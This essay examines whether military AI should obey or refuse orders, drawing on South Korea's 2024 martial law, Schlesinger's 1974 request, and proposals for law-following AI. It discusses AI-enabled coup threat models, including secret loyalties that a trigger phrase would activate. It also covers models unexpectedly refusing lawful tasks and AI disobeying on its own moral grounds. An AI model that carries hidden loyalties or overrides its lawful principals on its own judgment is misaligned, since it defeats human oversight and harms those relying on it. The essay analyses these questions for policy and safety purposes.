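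This argument supports excluding autonomous weapons better than it supports excluding mass surveillance. A company's engineers are well placed to judge whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer, but they have no special expertise in how far a government should be able to watch its citizens. On surveillance, Anthropic was acting on its values, as a company may when it chooses its customers, though an elected legislature has a better claim to settle the question. If the reason for a limit is the reliability of the models, the company ought to revisit the limit as the models improve.

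The two principles conflict less than the public dispute suggested. A supplier can state its limits before the sale, and the government can refuse to buy. Once the system is in use, nobody outside the government should be able to switch it off without approval. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two couldn't agree, and Lin's ruling left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic.

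Letting a supplier set limits works badly when the government has no other good supplier, as Ukraine found with Starlink, because the company's limits then come close to being a veto. The Defense Production Act gives the government a lawful way to compel a company, and courts can check how the government uses it. But Hegseth only threatened to invoke the Act, so no court had to decide whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model.

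An agreement signed in advance also would not cover a limit that nobody knew about. A model might refuse a lawful task for the first time during an attack because of something in its training that neither the company nor the testers had noticed. The company would not have decided to refuse, and its engineers could not reach the model to change it, so the crew would have to carry on without it.

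## South Korea's martial law and machines that might refuse an order

The law may require a soldier to refuse an order. In December 2024, several South Korean officers refused or stalled orders from their president, which gave parliament time to vote to end martial law. Machines that obeyed every properly signed order might not have given parliament that time. Some researchers want military AI to be able to refuse unlawful orders too, although a model that unexpectedly refuses a lawful task has a fault.

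### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government with impeachments and budget cuts. A proclamation then banned the activities of the Assembly and the political parties. But the constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law, so the outcome depended on whether 151 members could get into the building and vote to end it.

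| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:46 p.m. | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses to let military helicopters enter Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals |
| 11:40 p.m. | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 12:50–1:00 a.m. | The head of the special forces phones a brigade commander about removing lawmakers |
| About 1:00 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190–0 to end martial law |
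| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

The refusal that delayed the soldiers most may have been a routine one. According to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, Kim Moon-sang turned the helicopters away because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. He could have done that without any view on martial law. The helicopters arrived 54 minutes after his first refusal, though some of that was flying time, and the vote came about 80 minutes after they landed. If they had landed 40 minutes earlier, the soldiers would have had two hours to stop the vote, and fewer lawmakers would have been inside when they arrived.

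Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out of the National Assembly. He told his troops to wait before crossing the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands.

Other units did much of what their commanders asked. Special forces broke windows to enter the main building, and police blocked the entrances, so some lawmakers had to climb the fences. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, whose unit stormed the building, said his superior had asked whether he could keep 150 lawmakers out, according to The Korea Times (2024). He called himself an incompetent commander and said his soldiers' only fault was following his orders.

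That superior was Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, whose own part is harder to establish. Three days later he said the defence minister had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. "I knew it would be insubordination, but I did not carry out the task," he said (Bangkok Post's *Korean special forces chief defied order to seize lawmakers*). He later said that Yoon had also given him such an order, and that he had stopped it without telling the President (Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*).

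But one of Kwak's brigade commanders testified that Kwak had phoned him and passed on Yoon's order to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, cutting off the electricity if necessary. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* puts the call just before the vote. Kwak may have relayed the order and then let it lapse, in which case both accounts are partly true. He also had an obvious interest in being remembered for refusing. Yoon denied giving the order, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025).

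### When the orders became unlawful

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It found that he had told the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside", according to the translation in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. It also held that martial law had been unlawful from the start, because there was no war or comparable emergency, Yoon had informed his ministers without letting them deliberate, and they had not signed the declaration. Yoon argued that he had only meant to warn the public, but the judges replied that no "warning" form of martial law exists, as Eungi Hong, a South Korean judge, explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

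An officer at 10:30 p.m. could not have known most of this, since hardly anyone outside the room knew how the cabinet meeting had gone. The order to remove lawmakers was much easier to judge. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law, so even a valid declaration could not have justified stopping the vote. By about 1 a.m. the Assembly had voted to end martial law, and the constitution then required Yoon to comply.

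Yoon was president and commander-in-chief all night, but after the vote he no longer had the right to keep martial law in force. Software that checked only whether an order came from the president would have detected no change between 10:27 p.m. and 4:30 a.m.

The judges partly credited citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police for the quick vote. That description seems fair, because few officers openly refused anything. Most of the help came from people who asked questions, moved slowly or stopped short of the last step. The judges did not count the partial failure of Yoon's orders in his favour.

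The criminal courts took longer. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he was also appealing against a life sentence for rebellion at the time.

### A narrow duty to refuse

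Military law generally requires soldiers to obey orders. American courts-martial presume that an order is lawful, and soldiers who disobey do so at their own risk. The presumption doesn't cover plainly illegal orders, such as an order to commit murder. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war requires troops to refuse orders that would clearly violate that law, and gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example. Under the Rome Statute, someone who commits a war crime can't use a superior's order as a defence if the order was manifestly unlawful.

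When a soldier claims he was following orders, American courts ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was illegal. Lieutenant William Calley made that claim after his platoon killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in 1968. His defense failed because anyone would know that an order to shoot unarmed captives is illegal.

The duty to refuse plainly illegal orders does not extend to wars that soldiers think unwise, or to orders whose legality good lawyers dispute. It should stay narrow, because an army whose corporals reviewed every order could not fight, and generals who chose which government to obey would be dangerous. By this standard, Cho probably had a duty to refuse, because his orders were to remove elected lawmakers from their chamber. The helicopter pilots probably didn't, since flying across Seoul is not plainly a crime.

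The incentives also favour obedience. A soldier who wrongly refuses an order can go to prison, while one who carries out an order that isn't obviously illegal usually has a defence. Even mentioning the duty to refuse unlawful orders can be risky. In November 2025, after American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, a group of Democratic lawmakers made a video reminding troops of that duty. Salon (2026) reports that the Justice Department tried and failed to indict them. Hegseth moved to demote one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy pilot.

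### Schlesinger's request in 1974

In August 1974, soon after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, newspapers reported that during his last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had quietly asked senior officers to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Schlesinger was worried about Nixon's state of mind and the possible misuse of troops. No written instruction seems to have surfaced, and accounts differ over what he said and to whom.

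The Korean officers reacted to particular orders, whereas Schlesinger arranged in advance for any future orders to go through him. This changed little for ordinary operations, because the chain of command already ran through the Secretary. It mattered more for nuclear weapons, because a president can order their use without the Secretary's agreement. During a real attack, an officer who waited for Schlesinger might have been disobeying a lawful order.

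Nixon was still the President, though people often approve of Schlesinger's request because Nixon was drinking and under great strain. The lawful remedy was the Twenty-fifth Amendment, and a defence secretary with worse motives could have made the same request. Schlesinger at least needed generals to go along with him. In an automated force, an administrator could add an extra approver to the software, and the commanders might not find out until an order failed to arrive.

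### How AI forces could remove the brake

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize power even in an established democracy. Someone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, that need would disappear. They describe three ways it could happen:

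- A head of government or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into systems that pass every security test, and the military then deploys them.
- A few officials or executives get exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

Suppose President Yoon's martial law orders had gone to armed robots that accepted any order with the president's signature. The robots could have surrounded the Assembly before most lawmakers had left home, and no colonel would have asked what the orders were for. No army has a force like that yet. Most of the drones in Ukraine still need crews, and anyone in a crew might hesitate to carry out an order. As crews get smaller, fewer people are in a position to refuse, so this protection could weaken a good deal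 before anyone builds a fully robotic army.

However, obedient machines would make some coups harder. Military officers have led many coups against elected governments, and a colonel attempting one could not use tanks that obeyed only the lawful president. The danger Davidson and his co-authors describe is greatest when the person at the top of the chain of command is breaking the law.

They want AI developers to make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several institutions. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is a good defence against secret loyalties, since a plotter at one company would control only part of the force. It would not stop a president whom every supplier's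 machines obey, because that would require machines that can refuse orders.

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. An AI agent here is software that can do a skilled person's work on a computer. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

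The paper's main argument is that the threat of prison or a lawsuit restrains human officials whose conscience doesn't, but has no such effect on software. An AI henchman would have a reason to avoid a crime only if the crime might get its user into trouble. That reason may not apply when the user is a president, who may have immunity or be able to issue pardons.

In one scenario, set in 2032, a president is losing an election. The military has given her AI advisers that can send her orders directly down the chain of command if she can't reach the Secretary of Defense in a crisis. She uses one to order a team of hacking agents to kill her opponent, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to refuse the order, but a safeguard meant to preserve command in an emergency had removed the people who might have done so.

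The law has a gap here because legal duties bind persons, and software is not a person. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) says that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to follow it. O'Keefe and his co-authors would give AI agents legal duties without giving them the rights of persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical review of the proposal, compares this with Spanish law, which already recognises certain "entities without legal personality". A legislature could also avoid the problem by requiring the defence ministry to deploy only machines that refuse what a soldier would have to refuse.

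The machine would still need a way to decide what is legal. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues lean towards having it predict how a court would rule, assuming no bribed judges, hidden evidence or pardon. But they admit that many rules binding the executive never reach a court, and rules on the use of force often don't.

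### Two presidents and one force

Designers could give a military AI at least four rules about whom to obey. It could obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, refuse only clearly illegal orders, require several authorities to agree, or halt and refer the dispute to a named body. A hypothetical case shows how these rules differ.

A republic's president dies in a plane crash at 6 p.m. Vice President Adler had signed a resignation letter that morning, but it reached parliament only after the crash, so lawyers disagree about whether she had left office. If she had, the presidency passes to the speaker, Brandt. Three hundred armed robots guard the capital. At 7 p.m. Adler, citing a bomb threat, orders them to close the parliament building overnight. Brandt orders them to keep it open so that members can meet and settle the succession. Both orders carry valid digital signatures.

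| Design | Opposite orders about the building | An order from either claimant to shoot members who enter | Weakest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the top of the chain | The robots obey whoever their software lists as president | They obey if it comes from the listed president | The administrator who updates the list |
| Refuse clear illegality | Neither order is clearly illegal, so they need another rule | They refuse | False information about who is in the building |
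| Require several authorities | They change nothing until enough officials agree | They refuse unless enough officials agree | Officials whom a plotter can threaten, replace or kill |
| Halt and refer | They change nothing until the constitutional court names a commander | They don't shoot while the court decides | The link to the court, and the time it needs |

Under the first design, a technician may in effect choose the president. If the software automatically made the vice president the successor at 6 p.m., Adler controls the robots, but if somebody cancelled her credentials that morning, Brandt does. Either way, the robots act within seconds, before any judge has read the letter.

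The second design deals well with an order to commit a massacre, but badly with the orders that plotters are most likely to give. Sensible plotters would give a series of orders that each look reasonable, such as closing a building, guarding a television station, or escorting a judge home.

Whether requiring agreement works depends heavily on the details. Suppose the robots need signatures from any two of the president, the defence minister and the chief justice, and accept a signature from either claimant, Adler or Brandt, as the president's. Adler and the minister could then issue a valid order, and Brandt and the chief justice could issue the opposite one. Requiring all three signatures would prevent that, but anyone who kidnapped the minister could paralyse the force.

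Halting preserves whatever the robots were doing beforehand, so it can favor one side. It helps Brandt if the building was open at 6 p.m., but it helps Adler if she had already found a pretext to close it at 5 p.m. The court would also have to act quickly. South Korea's court took 111 days to decide Yoon's case, according to Hong, so the referral would have to go to a duty judge who could name a temporary commander within an hour or so.

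A foreign air raid during that hour would make a general halt disastrous. The best arrangement would probably keep air defences working under their existing orders, forbid robots from ever shooting at lawmakers, and require a second authority only for orders to use force against the country's own institutions. If the claimants disagreed, those orders would go to the judge. Someone would still have to write down which buildings and people count as institutions, and a plotter in office would try to change that list first.

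### Can a machine judge an order?

Doubts about whether software understands law well enough to refuse an order on legal grounds have weakened quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on a standard test of legal reasoning. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 never got above a B in 2022, but OpenAI's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025.

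When asked about an order to kill two survivors of a strike, a chatbot that the US military uses answered that the order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it, Futurism reports. The exchange first appeared in an anonymous Reddit post, but a military source got a similar answer. The case was easy because it closely resembles the manual's own example and the user had supplied the facts.

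Establishing the facts is often harder than knowing the law. Even robots that applied the constitution correctly might attack the National Assembly chamber if a president falsely told them that armed terrorists had taken it over. Soldiers at the door could look inside and recognise lawmakers they had seen on the news. A machine could also look if its designers had given it cameras and authorised it to check its briefing against what it detected. It could also request the purpose of the order, as Kim Moon-sang did.

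Identical machines would also make the same mistake. In Seoul, one colonel's unit broke in while another's waited across the river, and that variety helped parliament. A thousand copies of one model would probably all go in or all wait. Buying from several suppliers would restore some variety, but the force might then split in the middle of a legitimate operation.

An AI can also be too strict about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues don't think an AI must avoid every action that might be unlawful, because laws are often unclear and lawmakers don't expect perfect compliance with all of them. A rescue drone that refused to cross a closed road would be of little use. It makes sense for an AI weapon to follow the same rule as a soldier, refusing only clearly illegal orders and referring doubtful ones to a human lawyer if there is time.

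### Tricking a machine into refusing

An enemy who knew that a weapon refused illegal orders would try to make lawful ones look illegal. Its troops could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Its hackers could forge a court ruling that the government had fallen, and if the machines accepted it, the forgery might ground an air force. People fall for such tricks too, but it is hard to fool every officer in an army at once.

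Designers could require court rulings to carry a digital signature that outsiders can't forge. They could also program a machine to hand the decision to a person when it refuses an order, instead of returning to base, and to consider disputes over who governs only when its mission is inside the country. These measures would help, but the machine can't hand over a decision without a working communications link.

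*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems within the law, points out that military systems may also have to act alongside those of allies. Allies' laws differ. Germany, for example, has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. A German drone might therefore refuse to mark a target for an American cluster strike that is lawful for the Americans. An enemy could take advantage of this without tricking anyone, by studying which orders the allies' machines refuse.

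### Who would set the limits

Someone has to choose which laws a machine follows and how it interprets them. One question at the 2025 workshop was whether it should follow the text of a law or its purpose. That choice alone would change which orders it refuses. If engineers at a private company make such choices, they have more power than a supplier that writes limits into its contract, because the machine itself would enforce the engineers' limits.

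Supporters reply that the law is the best available source of limits because elected legislatures make it. It is easier to defend than a company's own moral principles. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes how an AI could handle conflicting obligations when planning its actions, and how it could refuse or modify an instruction on moral grounds. This ability may suit a household robot, but it would give a weapon's software more freedom to disobey than any soldier has.

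The commentators in Lawfare who discussed Anthropic's limits on Claude thought Congress should make the rules on military AI. That would be more legitimate, but it would not settle who interprets the rules. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the machines had to accept these, a president could declare an order lawful and then give it. If they followed the courts instead, a single judge might quickly change how the whole force behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. NSPM-11 ties the chain of command to a "lawful objective" but does not specify who decides what is lawful.

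A short list of prohibitions would leave less to interpret. A legislature could ban machines from using force to stop legislators from meeting, even in an emergency. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents obey the law even when told not to, before giving them any power. Testers from outside the defence ministry could do this by sending the machines realistic illegal orders under a valid presidential signature and counting how many they carry out. This test would catch a machine that was too obedient, but it could easily miss one with a secret loyalty that only a particular phrase would activate.
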